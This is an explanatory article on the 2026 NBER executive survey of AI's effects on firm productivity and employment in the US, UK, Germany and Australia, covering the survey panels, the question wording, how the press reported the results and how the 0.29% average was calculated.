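# Near-zero effects of AI on productivity and jobs in the 2026 NBER survey of executives

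## What did the survey find, in brief?

Between November 2025 and January 2026, nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered questions about artificial intelligence (AI) at their firms. About nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity over the past three years, and about the same share said it had made no difference to the number of people they employed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which reports the survey, estimates an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years and no change in employment.

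Those are small numbers for a technology that 69% of the firms were already using. Economists had already measured large gains from AI in particular jobs, such as customer support and writing assignments, but nobody knew how far those gains carried over to whole firms. In the survey, executives in four countries answered identically worded questions about AI's effects on their firms.

### The paper and its authors

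Thirteen economists wrote the paper. Seven work at central banks: Ivan Yotzov and Philip Bunn at the Bank of England; Kevin Foster, Aaron Jalca, Brent Meyer and Michael Navarrete at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, part of the US central banking system; and Pawel Smietanka at the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The other six are academics: Jose Maria Barrero at ITAM in Mexico, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis at Stanford, Paul Mizen at King's College London, Gregory Thwaites at Nottingham and Ben Zhe Wang at Macquarie University in Australia.

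The three central banks and Macquarie University each added the AI questions to a regular business survey they already ran. The Atlanta Fed asked them in November 2025, Macquarie in the first eight days of December, the Bundesbank in January 2026, and the Bank of England over all three months. The answers therefore cover the three years up to the winter of 2025–26, starting around the time ChatGPT appeared.

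Bloom told an audience at the San Francisco Fed that monetary policy depends on whether AI's effect is 10%, 1% or 0.1% (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, slides). Existing data gave little help. Yotzov and colleagues point out that recent estimates differed by more than a factor of ten even on the simpler question of how many firms use AI.

The paper is Working Paper 34836 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, non-profit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Economists use working papers to share their results with one another early, and the NBER distributes more than 1,200 a year. On its help page for the series, *Working Papers*, the NBER describes them as preliminary and invites other economists to suggest revisions before publication. The NBER's board of directors does not review them as it does the organisation's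 official publications, and journal referees have not yet seen them.

The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University ran the survey; the NBER only circulated the paper. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs provided the funding. On the title page, Yotzov and colleagues state that the views are their own and not those of the central banks or the NBER.

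### The main results

In this survey, labour productivity means the volume of sales per employee, as the executive judges it. Volume is the quantity sold, so a firm that only raises its prices has not become more productive by this measure.

The realised effect of AI is the change that an executive attributes to AI at their own firm over the past three years. The firm may have grown for other reasons, so the executive has to judge how much of the change, if any, came from AI. The expected effect is the change that the executive predicts AI will cause at the firm over the next three years.

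The table gives the headline results for the four countries together. Everything in it after the first row is a realised effect.

| Result | All four countries |
|---|---|
| Firms that use at least one AI technology | 69% |
| Firms reporting no effect on productivity | 89% |
| Firms reporting no effect on employment | just over 90% |
| Average effect on productivity over three years | +0.29% |
| Average effect on employment over three years | 0.00% |

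The first figure includes every firm that has adopted at least one technology on a list ranging from text-writing software to robots and driverless vehicles, however little the firm uses it. The most common was text generation with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which 41% of firms used.

The average productivity gain is 0.29% in total over the three years, or about 0.1% a year. A firm that would have sold 1,000 units per employee without AI would sell about 1,003 with it. This gain is towards the bottom of Bloom's scale of 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

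The 0.29% figure is also an average over all firms, including the 89% that reported no effect and so count as zero. The NBER's summary from May, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), is easy to misread on this point because it gives the figure in a sentence about the minority of firms that did report effects. Those firms must have reported well over 0.29% on average to bring the overall figure that high.

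The zero for employment is also an average. Just under one executive in ten reported a change in the number of employees. Some thought AI had added jobs and others thought it had removed them, and these effects almost exactly offset each other across the four countries. Yotzov and colleagues add the productivity and employment effects to get an implied effect on output of 0.28% (rounding makes this 0.01 percentage points lower than the sum of the two reported figures).

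The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they had seen so far.

### Why different percentages circulate

Accounts of the survey put the share of firms that saw no effect at "over 80%", "89%", "nearly 90%" or "nine in ten". All of these figures come from the same survey answers.

The confusion began with the abstract. In the February version, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that "over 80%" of firms reported no impact on either employment or productivity. A few pages later, they gave more precise figures of 89% for productivity and more than 90% for employment. They changed the abstract to "nine-in-ten" when they revised the paper in March.

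The average effects for each country in the paper's closing table are the same in the February and March versions, to the second decimal place. The abstract was reworded, however, and a reader who compared only the two abstracts might conclude that the results had got worse. The March version also gives the share of firms using AI as 69% instead of "around 70%", and omits a claim to be presenting the first representative international data on the subject.

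However, Yotzov and colleagues kept the older "more than 80 percent" wording in the abstract when the Atlanta Fed issued the paper in its own series on 24 March. Readers can therefore find either figure under the same title, depending on which institution's website they use.

In the survey, 89% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their productivity, and just over 90% reported no effect on employment. "Over 80%" is correct for either finding, but it may have been chosen to describe the firms that saw neither effect. That share must be between about 79%, if entirely different firms saw the two effects, and about 89%, if largely the same firms saw both. "Over 80%" would be a fair description of most of that range, but neither the paper nor its new abstract makes clear whether this is what the figure means.

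Yotzov and colleagues also wrote, imprecisely, in the February abstract that one quarter of executives did not use AI themselves, and that figure was widely repeated. Their detailed results put the share at 28% for the four countries combined and 25% for the UK.

### How the press reported it

On 17 February 2026, the American business magazine Fortune published Rogelberg (2026), *Thousands of CEOs just admitted AI had no impact on employment*, which gave the share of firms seeing no impact as "nearly 90%". Other outlets followed within days. Landymore's *A Huge Survey of CEOs and Other Execs Just Found Something Damning*, on the technology site Futurism, cited Fortune and gave the share as around 90%.

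Reporters who worked from the abstract used the lower number. Tom's Hardware, a computing site, wrote that over 80% of companies reported no productivity gains. The Week's *Is AI really enabling productivity gains?* cited The Register in reporting that more than 80% of the executives saw no effect. Greenberg's *80% of Execs See No Impact From AI on Employment or Productivity* dropped the word "over", which left its figure about nine percentage points below the survey's result. Several of these reports also described the survey as the NBER's own.

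Rogelberg's story compared the survey's findings to an older puzzle. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth had fallen from 2.9% in the years from 1948 to 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, just as computers were spreading through offices. The gains didn't come until the 1990s. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had recently made a similar remark about AI, and Rogelberg presented the survey as new evidence that the same pattern was recurring.

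The parallel with Solow's observation is reasonable up to a point. In both cases a technology spread quickly and its benefits were hard to find. But Solow was talking about national statistics, whereas the survey collects executives' opinions about their own firms. An executive can overlook a gain that would show up in the accounts, or credit AI with a gain that had another cause.

The "no impact" headlines are more plainly wrong about the average. Most executives reported no impact, but among those who did see a change in productivity, gains outweighed losses in all four countries, so the average was above zero in each. Rogelberg's article includes the forecast gain of 1.4% but not the 0.29% gain that executives reported for the past. The updated version that Fortune ran in April, Rogelberg (2026), *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*, also omits the 0.29%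 figure.

On 22 August, Fortune published Mark Ma's article *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The headline's "hasn't boosted" describes this survey better than "no impact" because it covers both the 89% of executives who saw no effect and the few who saw a negative one.

Bloom, one of the paper's authors, drew a very different lesson from the survey than journalists did. In his March slides he reported "little impact" over the past three years but called the forecasts huge, and wrote that the results had made him significantly more optimistic about growth. He gave more weight to what executives expected than to what they had seen so far, which is what journalists led with.

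The paper doesn't support the phrase "thousands of CEOs" either. Yotzov and colleagues give no count of chief executives across the four countries. In the UK survey, where they give a full breakdown by job title, 64.4% of respondents are finance chiefs and only 13.8% are chief executives. ITPro's headline, *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains*, also describes the respondents as CEOs and repeats the error about zero gains. Rogelberg's own text is more careful and refers to chief executives, chief financial officers and other executives.

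## Who answered, and how reliable are their answers?

The AI questions went to four standing business survey panels, whose members report regularly on their sales, prices and staff. Executives didn't join these panels to give their views on AI, so neither enthusiasts nor sceptics had a special reason to take part. But the panels differ in age, in the firms they cover and in how they find executives, and Yotzov and colleagues tested only the US and UK panels against official statistics and later results.

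### The four panels

| | SBU | DMP | BOP-F | BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Decision Maker Panel | Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms | Business Outlook Scenarios Survey |
| Country | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
| Run by | Atlanta Fed | Bank of England, with King's College London and the University of Nottingham | Bundesbank | Macquarie University |
| Started | 2014 | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
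| Firms covered | From 1 employee | From 10 employees | From 1 employee, or sales above €12,500 a year | Small, medium and large |
| Answers on AI | About 1,000 | About 1,900 | About 2,500 | 602 |
| Employment-weighted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The US count is the panel's usual monthly intake, and the UK count is the total of nearly 6,000 minus the counts for the other three countries.

To build the SBU, Atlanta Fed staff bought lists of firms from the data company Dun & Bradstreet (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022). The mix of industries reflected US economic output, and firms were chosen at random within each industry. Staff approached each firm's finance chief or controller, or another senior executive if it had neither. About 49% of the people they reached agreed to join, and about 45% of members answered in an average month, so roughly 22 of every 100 executives reached would answer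 a given survey. The smallest firms answered least often, at 31% a month for those with one to four employees, against 51% for those with 50 to 249.

In the UK, a team at Nottingham recruits firms to the Decision Maker Panel by telephoning businesses picked at random from a commercial database and asking for the finance chief first. Eligible firms can also ask to join through a link on the panel's website. Bunn, Bloom and colleagues (2024) report in *The Decision Maker Panel* that the median member firm has 76 employees, while the mean is 525 because a few members are very large.

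UK members complete just over 20% of the questionnaires they receive. The rate is 50–55% among firms that have answered at least once in the past year. Larger and more productive firms are somewhat more likely to take part, and they are more likely to use AI. Bunn and colleagues consider the bias from firm size minimal and correct for it by weighting.

A low response rate biases results most when the firms that answer differ from the rest on the subject of the questions. Bunn and colleagues checked for this with Brexit, the event that prompted the Bank of England to set up the panel. They found that 24% of members had held a positive view of leaving the EU, while 23% of comparable managers in a national election study reported voting for it. This suggests that the panel was not badly skewed on Brexit, but their guide appeared before the panel's first AI questions in February 2025, so it contains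 no such check for AI.

According to *Bundesbank Online Panel* (Boddin, Köhler and Smietanka, 2022), the Bundesbank first contacts firms by post, in letters addressed to management, and the polling company forsa collects the answers online. The bank draws its sample at random from about a million firms, in proportion to their industry, region and size. About 60% of first-time participants agree to continue, and each then receives a questionnaire once a quarter. The register behind the sample is about two years out of date, so it misses the newest firms. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in all four panels, noting that AI may create jobs at new firms outside their samples.

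BOSS is by far the youngest panel. Macquarie launched it in June 2024 (Wang, Sheen and colleagues, 2026, *Meet the BOSS*), 18 months before it included the AI questions. It is also the only panel with unweighted results, so a firm with ten employees counts as much as one with 10,000.

These differences complicate any comparison between countries. In Australia, 79% of executives reported no effect on productivity, compared with 89% to 91% in the other three countries. With 602 answers, the sampling error on the Australian share is about three percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Australian firms may really have seen more change, but the gap could also come from the lack of weighting or from how Macquarie finds its respondents, and the survey data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

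Germany and the UK are also hard to compare because the German panel can include very small firms, such as a bakery with three employees, that the UK panel excludes. Weighting by employment limits these firms' influence on the German average, but the UK sample still lacks them.

### Why the authors prefer unpaid panels

A researcher who wants to survey executives can get answers much faster by paying an online survey company to find them, but people who aren't executives may pretend to be. Yotzov and colleagues cite Chandler and Paolacci's 2017 article *Lie for a Dime* for the finding that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of narrow groups. They also cite Bell and Gift's *Fraud in Online Surveys*.

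Even a low rate of lying can produce a share this high when the target group is rare, and the share rises as the group gets rarer. Suppose 1,000 people on a paid survey site see a questionnaire for finance chiefs, and ten of them really are finance chiefs. If just 4% of the other 990 lie to qualify, about 40 impostors join the ten genuine respondents, and four in five answers come from impostors.

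The SBU and DMP avoid impostors by choosing the firm first. Staff phone to confirm each person's position and company before moving them to the online survey. Neither panel pays its members, which Yotzov and colleagues regard as an advantage because it removes the motive to pretend. They suggest that executives take part to share their views, keep up a relationship with the central bank and see the results, and perhaps from a sense of civic duty.

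This defence applies most clearly to the US and the UK. The German panel relies on a letter to a registered business address, which would stop most outside impostors but not a junior employee who opens it. The Bundesbank therefore asks respondents for their position and monitors who answers. For BOSS, Yotzov and colleagues mention checking the data for falsified answers, but don't describe telephone checks or say whether respondents are paid.

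Busy people can ignore unpaid panels. For a question about AI, this is probably a smaller problem than impostors, who have no firm to describe. A genuine executive who answers one survey in five still knows something about the firm.

### Which jobs the respondents hold

In the UK panel, 64.4% of respondents are finance chiefs, 13.8% are chief executives, 14.8% hold other senior management posts and 7.1% hold other jobs. The US panel is more mixed. Chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers make up 70% of its respondents, compared with 87% in Australia. Yotzov and colleagues describe the German respondents as chief executives and finance chiefs but do not give the share of each.

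The UK and US figures are averages across surveys from 2017 to 2025 (January 2017 to January 2025 for the US). They describe the panels' usual respondents, and the mix of those who answered the AI questions may have been slightly different.

Finance chiefs are well placed to answer questions about sales and headcount because they see both figures regularly, and at a firm with 76 employees they are likely to know most of what goes on. They are less likely to notice that a designer now finishes a draft in half the time, unless the saving increases sales or reduces the payroll. A panel made up mainly of finance chiefs should therefore detect gains that have reached the accounts more reliably than gains still confined to individual tasks.

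Respondents may answer without looking anything up. Half of UK respondents finish the questionnaire within about seven and a half minutes, and the UK panel's organisers tell members that best guesses are acceptable. In Germany, respondents can pause the survey to ask colleagues for information.

### Do the panels track the wider economy?

Yotzov and colleagues test the quality of their data in two ways. First, they compare about ten years of sales growth in the SBU and DMP with GDP growth, and employment growth with national payroll data. The survey and national figures move closely together before, during and after the pandemic, and the researchers conclude that their surveys are "accurate and representative of macro aggregates".

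The chart can't support all of that. Its note explains that the authors adjusted the survey data to have the same mean and variance as the official series. The adjustment works like this:

adjusted value = official mean + (survey value − survey mean) × (official standard deviation ÷ survey standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how widely a series varies around its average. Suppose sales growth in a panel averages 8% with a standard deviation of six percentage points, while official growth averages 4% with a standard deviation of three. If the panel reports 14% growth in a quarter, one standard deviation above its average, the chart shows 7%. After the adjustment, both lines have the same average and standard deviation, whatever the executives originally reported.

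The chart shows only whether the panel's reported growth rises and falls with the economy's. If it does, that is useful evidence that the respondents know how business is going. But a panel that overstated growth by five points in every quarter would produce the same chart. This matters because the survey's main result is a level close to zero. A constant bias of half a percentage point would be larger than the 0.29% productivity gain, and this test couldn't detect it.

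The evidence on levels is better for the UK. Bunn and colleagues also plot the survey data against official statistics without the adjustment. They still find a strong alignment, though they say the adjustment helps with "some of the levels differences". These differences arise partly because their official measure of sales covers the whole economy and the panel doesn't.

They also matched members' answers to the accounts their firms file by law, and the two agreed closely on sales and employment. Each point in the charts of this comparison averages 5% of the observations, which hides errors at individual firms, but the figures are not rescaled. During the pandemic, the share of staff that members reported as furloughed (on government-subsidised leave) also matched the tax authority's figures very closely. Together, these checks give good grounds for trusting UK executives on facts that their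 firms record.

The growth comparison does not include the German and Australian panels, which together supplied just over half of the answers on AI. But Boddin and colleagues compared German answers with administrative records. The region, sales and employment that firms reported broadly matched the records, while their reported industry matched less well.

Nearly all this evidence comes from the people who run the panels. Five of the ten people who wrote the UK guide also wrote *Firm Data on AI*, and Smietanka co-wrote both the German data report and the AI paper. Few outsiders have worked on these checks, though that doesn't make them wrong.

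### How good are the executives' forecasts?

For the second test, Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' forecasts of their own firms' growth over the coming year with the growth the firms reported a year later. They say the forecasts line up "tightly" with the results, and they take this as a reason for confidence in executives' predictions about AI.

The slopes on the charts are 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment. Forecasts that were right on average at every level would give a slope of 1. If one firm forecasts 15% sales growth and another forecasts 5%, the first will on average grow about five points faster, rather than the ten points the forecasts implied. The forecasts therefore help predict which firms will grow faster, but the differences between them are about twice as large as the differences in actual growth.

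The sample sizes show that these are UK results. The sales slope is based on 35,857 pairs of forecasts and outcomes and the employment slope on 40,717, whereas Altig and colleagues counted only about 13,000 US forecasts on each topic up to July 2022. For the US, *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by largely the same team, found that firms' expectations strongly predicted their growth.

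A slope near 0.5 isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgement. Some of the recorded forecasts are simply mistakes. Bunn and colleagues discard about 4.6% of sales forecasts as extreme values, and these often come from firms that entered the amount of their sales where the survey asks for a growth rate. Smaller slips probably remain. Random errors in the recorded forecasts pull the slope towards zero:

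slope = variance of true forecasts ÷ (variance of true forecasts + variance of errors)

The formula assumes that the true forecasts are right on average. If the errors vary as much as the true forecasts do, the slope is 0.5 even though the executives are unbiased. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the shortfall comes from such errors and how much from executives who expect too much or too little.

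Each point in the charts is also an average over many firms, so points that fall along a straight line can hide large errors by individual executives. This matters less for the AI results, because the headline numbers are averages too, and individual errors partly cancel. Bunn and colleagues found that the panel's average forecasts were usually close to the average outcome, except when there were large surprises, such as the pandemic and, for prices, Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If AI turns out to be a surprise of that size, the panel's accuracy in ordinary years will be weak evidence that its AI forecasts are right.

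The track record also comes partly from executives who did not answer this survey. Guynn, in slides on the Atlanta Fed's surveys, reported that SBU responses had risen by 80% in twelve months, so many of the US executives who answered in November 2025 had probably joined too recently to contribute much to the panel's record. BOSS was too new to have much of a record, since by December 2025 only its forecasts from 2024 were a year old.

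### Can executives isolate the effect of AI?

Both tests concern total growth in sales and employment. The AI questions are harder because an executive has to compare the firm with how it would have been without AI, and the accounts only show the firm as it is.

Suppose a wholesaler's sales per employee have risen by 6% in three years. Over that time it has replaced its warehouse software, dropped an unprofitable product line and started using a language model to answer customers' emails. Its finance chief may report the 6% perfectly, and would pass both of the authors' tests, but have no reliable way to divide it among the three causes.

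Ordinary fluctuations in sales and employment make AI's effect even harder to judge. In the US panel, Altig and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points in firms' annual sales growth and about 15 points in their employment growth. A total gain of 2% or 3% from AI over three years would be very hard to pick out by eye. Some executives who reported no impact from AI may have meant that they couldn't see one.

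To check the executives' judgement, researchers would need firms where someone has measured output with and without AI, for instance by giving the tools to some teams before others. They could then ask the executives for their own estimates and compare these with the measured effect.

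## What exactly were the executives asked?

Executives answered two questions about AI's effects so far, one on jobs and one on sales. Yotzov and colleagues asked how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected "the number of employees in your business over the past three years". The other question had the same wording, but replaced the number of employees with "the volume of sales per employee". For each question, executives picked one of five answers rather than entering a figure.

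Neither question, as Yotzov and colleagues quote them, uses the word "productivity", which is the researchers' term for sales per employee. When they put the questions to about 3,000 US employees in December 2025, they added "productivity" in brackets after "sales per worker". Executives saw only the phrase about sales, so they had little reason to count hours saved.

### The five answers

| Answer | Meaning in the paper | Meaning on the German questionnaire |
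|---|---|---|
| Large positive | Increase of more than 5% | Increase of 5% or more |
| Small positive | Increase of less than 5% | Increase of less than 5% |
| No impact | No impact | "No significant impact" |
| Small negative | Decrease of less than 5% | Decrease of less than 5% |
| Large negative | Decrease of more than 5% | Decrease of 5% or more |

"Positive" here only means an increase. On the employment question, a large positive impact means a workforce more than 5% bigger than it would have been without AI.

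The 5% refers to the whole three years, or about 1.6% a year. A firm that gained 1.5% a year from AI would therefore tick "small", although that much extra growth would be welcome in many economies. "Large" covers both a 6% gain and a 60% gain. To calculate averages, Yotzov and colleagues had to assign a value to each answer.

The survey has no numerical threshold between a small effect and no effect. If AI had raised a firm's sales per employee by 0.5%, its finance chief could correctly tick either "increase by less than 5%" or "No significant impact" on the German questionnaire. This ambiguity matters because the survey's average productivity gain is only 0.29%.

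The Bundesbank used a finer scale for another question in the same questionnaire, which asked users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) how their greater use of it had changed productivity in 2025. That question had seven answers. The middle one covered changes of up to 1% in either direction, so a firm with a 0.5% gain would choose it. Larger gains were split into 1–2%, 3–5% and 6% or more.

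### Differences between the countries

The German questions differed slightly from those in the other three countries, although Yotzov and colleagues describe the questions as identical in all four. The Bundesbank publishes an English version of every questionnaire for the German panel, which Boddin and colleagues describe. In the questionnaire for January to March 2026, the productivity question refers to "sales per employee", without the word "volume". German respondents could also choose "Don't know" or decline to answer.

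The most important difference is who received the questions. The Bundesbank asked about past effects only if a firm had just reported using at least one AI technology. About 35% of German firms reported using none, so their executives could not answer "no impact".

Yet Yotzov and colleagues report that 91% of German firms saw no effect on productivity, and they don't explain how they treated the non-users that skipped the question. If they counted these firms as "no impact", the 9% that reported an effect make up about 14% of German AI users. If they left them out, only 9% of AI users reported an effect, and the German average describes AI users rather than all firms. It would be natural to count non-users as zero in a paper about all firms, but the published results fit either reading.

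### Comparing the firm with itself

As a formula, the comparison between the firm with AI and the same firm without it is:

effect of AI = (sales volume per employee now ÷ sales volume per employee now if there had been no AI) − 1

The executive can observe only the top half of the fraction, so each answer is a judgement.

The relevant comparison is with how the firm would be now without AI. Comparing it with how it was three years ago can give the wrong sign. For example, a hotel group's sales volume per employee might have fallen by 4% since 2022 because fewer people are travelling, but without its AI booking system the fall would have been 6%. AI has therefore raised sales per employee by about 2% (0.96 ÷ 0.94), and the right answer is "small positive". An executive who looks only at the decline may conclude that AI did nothing.

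The UK panel's organisers know about this problem. In the Decision Maker Panel's *May 2025 DMP Questions* (2025), they asked how new US tariffs would affect members' sales, with five answer options similar to those for the AI questions, and told members to "answer relative to what you expect would otherwise have happened". The AI questions, as Yotzov and colleagues quote them, include no such instruction, and only the word "affected" implies the comparison. The German questionnaire has notes under many of its questions, but none under the AI questions.

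It is also unclear whose adoption of AI counts. In the quoted wording, "in your business" applies to employees and sales, but not necessarily to the AI. A translation agency that has never used AI might have lost half its customers to ChatGPT. Its owner could fairly report a large negative impact on employment, or could reason that the agency has not adopted AI and tick "no impact". Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Teutloff and others that found ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50%. In Germany, the translation agency wouldn't have received the question.

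Executives' answers can also depend on how they are asked to make the comparison. The CFO Survey is a separate survey of US finance chiefs by Duke University and the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks. Its *AI Survey Appendix* distinguishes the productivity change that finance chiefs report from the productivity change implied by the revenue growth they report.

### What "volume of sales per employee" measures

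Volume, unlike revenue, leaves out price changes, so the measure is:

sales volume per employee = (revenue ÷ average price) ÷ number of employees

The difference between volume and revenue matters for AI because competition can lead companies to pass savings on to customers through lower prices. Suppose each employee at a translation agency used to translate a million words a year at 10p a word, bringing in £100,000. With AI, each translates 1.25 million words, but customers pay 8p a word. Revenue per employee is still £100,000, while volume per employee has risen by 25%. An executive who reads "volume" carefully ticks "large positive", but one who thinks in pounds, or who answers the German version without the word "volume", may well tick "no impact".

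UK executives at least have practice reporting the components. They regularly give their panel revenue and the average change in prices in one questionnaire, and employment in another. But they still have to combine the three themselves.

Sales per employee also differs from value added per employee, which many economists prefer. Value added is revenue minus the cost of goods and services bought from other firms. A firm with ten employees might have £1 million in sales and spend £400,000 on goods and services from other firms. It might then replace two employees with an AI service that costs £100,000 a year, while sales stay the same.

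| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Sales per employee | £100,000 | £125,000 | +25% |
| Value added | £600,000 | £500,000 | −17% |
| Value added per employee | £60,000 | £62,500 | +4% |

Subtracting the cost of the AI service removes most of the apparent gain. Sales per employee can therefore overstate a firm's gain when it buys a service to do work that its own staff used to do.

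Elsewhere in the paper, Yotzov and colleagues report that more productive UK firms are more likely to use AI, and there they measure productivity as value added per employee, taken from company accounts. The Bundesbank's question about generative AI also defines labour productivity by value added, so some German executives saw two measures of productivity in one questionnaire.

Finally, sales per employee doesn't account for hours worked. Part-time staff count as employees in the regular UK and German employment questions, so a person who works two days a week counts as much as one who works five. If AI allowed an office to do the same work in four days instead of five, output per hour would rise by 25%, but sales per employee would not change.

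### A firm that saves time and reports nothing

An insurance broker has 20 employees who each work 40 hours a week and together handle 4,000 policies a year, or 200 each. The broker buys an AI tool that drafts letters and summarises claims, which saves each employee two hours a week. The total saving is 40 hours a week, equivalent to one full-time job.

The number of customers stays the same, and no employees leave. Staff use the time to check documents more carefully and to clear their inboxes before going home. The firm still handles 200 policies per employee at the same prices, so the finance chief is correct to answer "no impact" to both questions.

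The answer changes only if the broker uses the saved time to take on more business or cut staff. If it finds 100 new customers with one policy each, volume per employee rises by 2.5%, a small positive effect. If it lets one person go instead, 19 people handle the same 4,000 policies, and volume per employee rises by 5.3%, a large positive effect. Employment then falls by exactly 5%, which counts as large in the German questionnaire but falls between two categories in the paper's description.

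### What "no impact" can mean

An executive might tick "no impact" on productivity for any of these reasons:

- The firm doesn't use AI. About 31% of firms in the four countries use none, and if all of them count as "no impact", they supply about a third of those answers.
- The firm uses AI, but its sales per employee are exactly what they would have been otherwise.
- AI has had an effect that is too small for the executive to notice, or to call significant.
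- Gains and losses cancel out. A sales team may sell more with AI while the firm hires extra staff to run and check the new systems.
- The benefit lies outside the measure, as with the insurance broker's more careful checking.
- The executive doesn't know.

Quality is the most obvious benefit that a count of sales can miss. In the CFO Survey, researchers ask separately about AI's effects on revenue and on the quality of a firm's output, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Codebook*. They added the quality question late, though, and the codebook records only 42 responses, so the answers give little idea of how common such improvements are. Better quality may eventually raise sales by bringing in customers, but making work less tedious may never affect them.

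The last reason on the list is a common worry with scales of this kind. An unsure respondent may choose the middle answer because it seems safest. Wording can change what firms report about AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes a disagreement between US surveys over AI adoption mostly to measurement, and points to differences in how the surveys phrase their questions. That evidence is about whether firms use AI, not about its effects. Yotzov and colleagues report no test of the middle answer, such as giving half the executives a scale without one.

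The executives' forecasts suggest that uncertainty isn't the main reason so many chose "no impact" for the past. Given the same five answers, only 60% predicted that AI would have "no impact" on productivity over the next three years, compared with 89% who chose that answer for the past. The future is harder to know, so if doubt alone led people to choose the middle answer, more of them should have chosen it when forecasting. However, executives considered the past and the future together, so some may have used their two answers to say that little had happened yet but something would.

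### What the three years cover

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Every respondent's three-year period began within about two months of that date, so it covers almost all of the time in which an ordinary firm could have used this kind of chatbot.

The past three years cover much less of the history of other AI. The survey's list of technologies includes robots and machine learning for data processing, which some firms had adopted long before 2022. A warehouse that bought its robots in 2019 may have seen most of the benefit by 2021. Its manager could correctly report that the robots had no impact over the past three years, even if they had transformed the business before then.

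Many other firms had only recently started using AI. In the UK, the share using at least one AI technology rose from 61% in February to April 2025 to 71% the following winter, which implies that at least one in seven of the firms using AI that winter had started within the past year. Many UK respondents had also only recently started using AI at work themselves. The share who never did so fell from 45% to 25% over roughly the same months.

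The question is harder to answer if a firm started using AI late in the three-year period. Suppose a firm introduced an AI tool in July 2025 that immediately raised sales volume per employee by 6%. At the end of December, sales volume per employee was 6% higher than it would have been without AI, but the average gain over the full three years was only 1%, because the firm had used the tool for six of the 36 months. Yotzov and colleagues label their results "cumulative", which fits the 6% better, but an executive could read "over the past three years" as asking for either figure.

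New tools usually take time to affect sales per employee, because staff have to learn them and the firm then has to win more business or change its staffing. A finance chief who answered in December 2025 would not yet have had that year's final accounts, and a firm that adopted AI that autumn would have had only a few weeks to see a result.

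## How was the 0.29% productivity gain calculated?

Yotzov and colleagues gave each of the five possible answers a number, averaged the numbers within each country, and then averaged the results across the four countries. Choosing the numbers took the most judgement, because executives had reported only the direction of an effect and whether it was larger or smaller than 5%.

### From five answers to one average

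An answer of "large positive impact" counts as +7.5%, "small positive impact" as +2.5%, "no impact" as 0%, "small negative impact" as −2.5%, and "large negative impact" as −7.5%.

Yotzov and colleagues don't explain these choices, but 2.5% is the midpoint between zero and 5%. The large category has no upper limit, but 7.5% would be its midpoint if it ended at 10%. They treated the executives' own use of AI similarly, counting "1 to 5 hours a week" as 3 hours and "more than 5 hours" as 7.5.

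The average for a country is then:

average gain = 7.5 × (share with large gains − share with large losses) + 2.5 × (share with small gains − share with small losses)

The share of firms answering "no impact" doesn't appear in the formula because that answer counts as zero. These firms still pull the average down because they reduce the shares in the other categories.

The table below uses the UK as an example. There, 89% of respondents reported no impact and the average gain was 0.29%, the same as for the four countries together. Both figures are published, but the split of the other 11% is invented to make the sum match the published average.

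| Answer | Share of firms (split invented) | Assigned value | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large positive | 2.3% | +7.5% | +0.1725 |
| Small positive | 7.2% | +2.5% | +0.1800 |
| No impact | 89.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Small negative | 1.0% | −2.5% | −0.0250 |
| Large negative | 0.5% | −7.5% | −0.0375 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.29% |

In this example, three times as many firms report small gains as large ones, but the two groups add almost the same amount to the average. A few firms in the outer categories can therefore change the average considerably.

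The method can be checked against the executives' forecasts for the next three years, which give real shares of firms. In those forecasts, 25% of firms expected a small productivity gain, 12% a large one and 60% no impact. With a small gain counted as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, the first two groups add 0.625 and 0.90 percentage points, or 1.525 in total. The remaining firms, about 3%, expected a loss. If all of those losses were small, they subtract 0.075 points, which gives 1.45%. The published forecast is 1.44%, so the method works as described.

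### Weighting firms by employment

For the US, the UK and Germany, the shares in the formula weight each firm by its number of employees. Suppose nine firms with 100 employees each report no impact, and one firm with 300 employees reports a small gain, which counts as 2.5%. If every firm counts equally, 10% of firms report a gain and the average is 0.25%. With employment weights, the large firm has 300 of the 1,200 employees, so the share is 25% and the average is 0.625%.

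Because the UK results are weighted by employment, "89% of firms" means firms that employ 89% of the workforce covered by the survey. The unweighted share of firms could be higher or lower. Australia's results are unweighted, so 79% there means 79% of the firms that answered.

Employment weights suit a survey about jobs, and they stop thousands of tiny businesses from deciding the result, but they suit sales per employee less well. For example, a wholesaler and a care home might each have 100 employees, with annual sales of £50 million and £5 million. If AI raises the wholesaler's sales by 2.5% and doesn't change the care home's, the employment-weighted average gain is 1.25%. But the two firms' combined sales rise from £55 million to £56.25 million with the same 200 employees, so their combined sales per employee rise by 2.3%.

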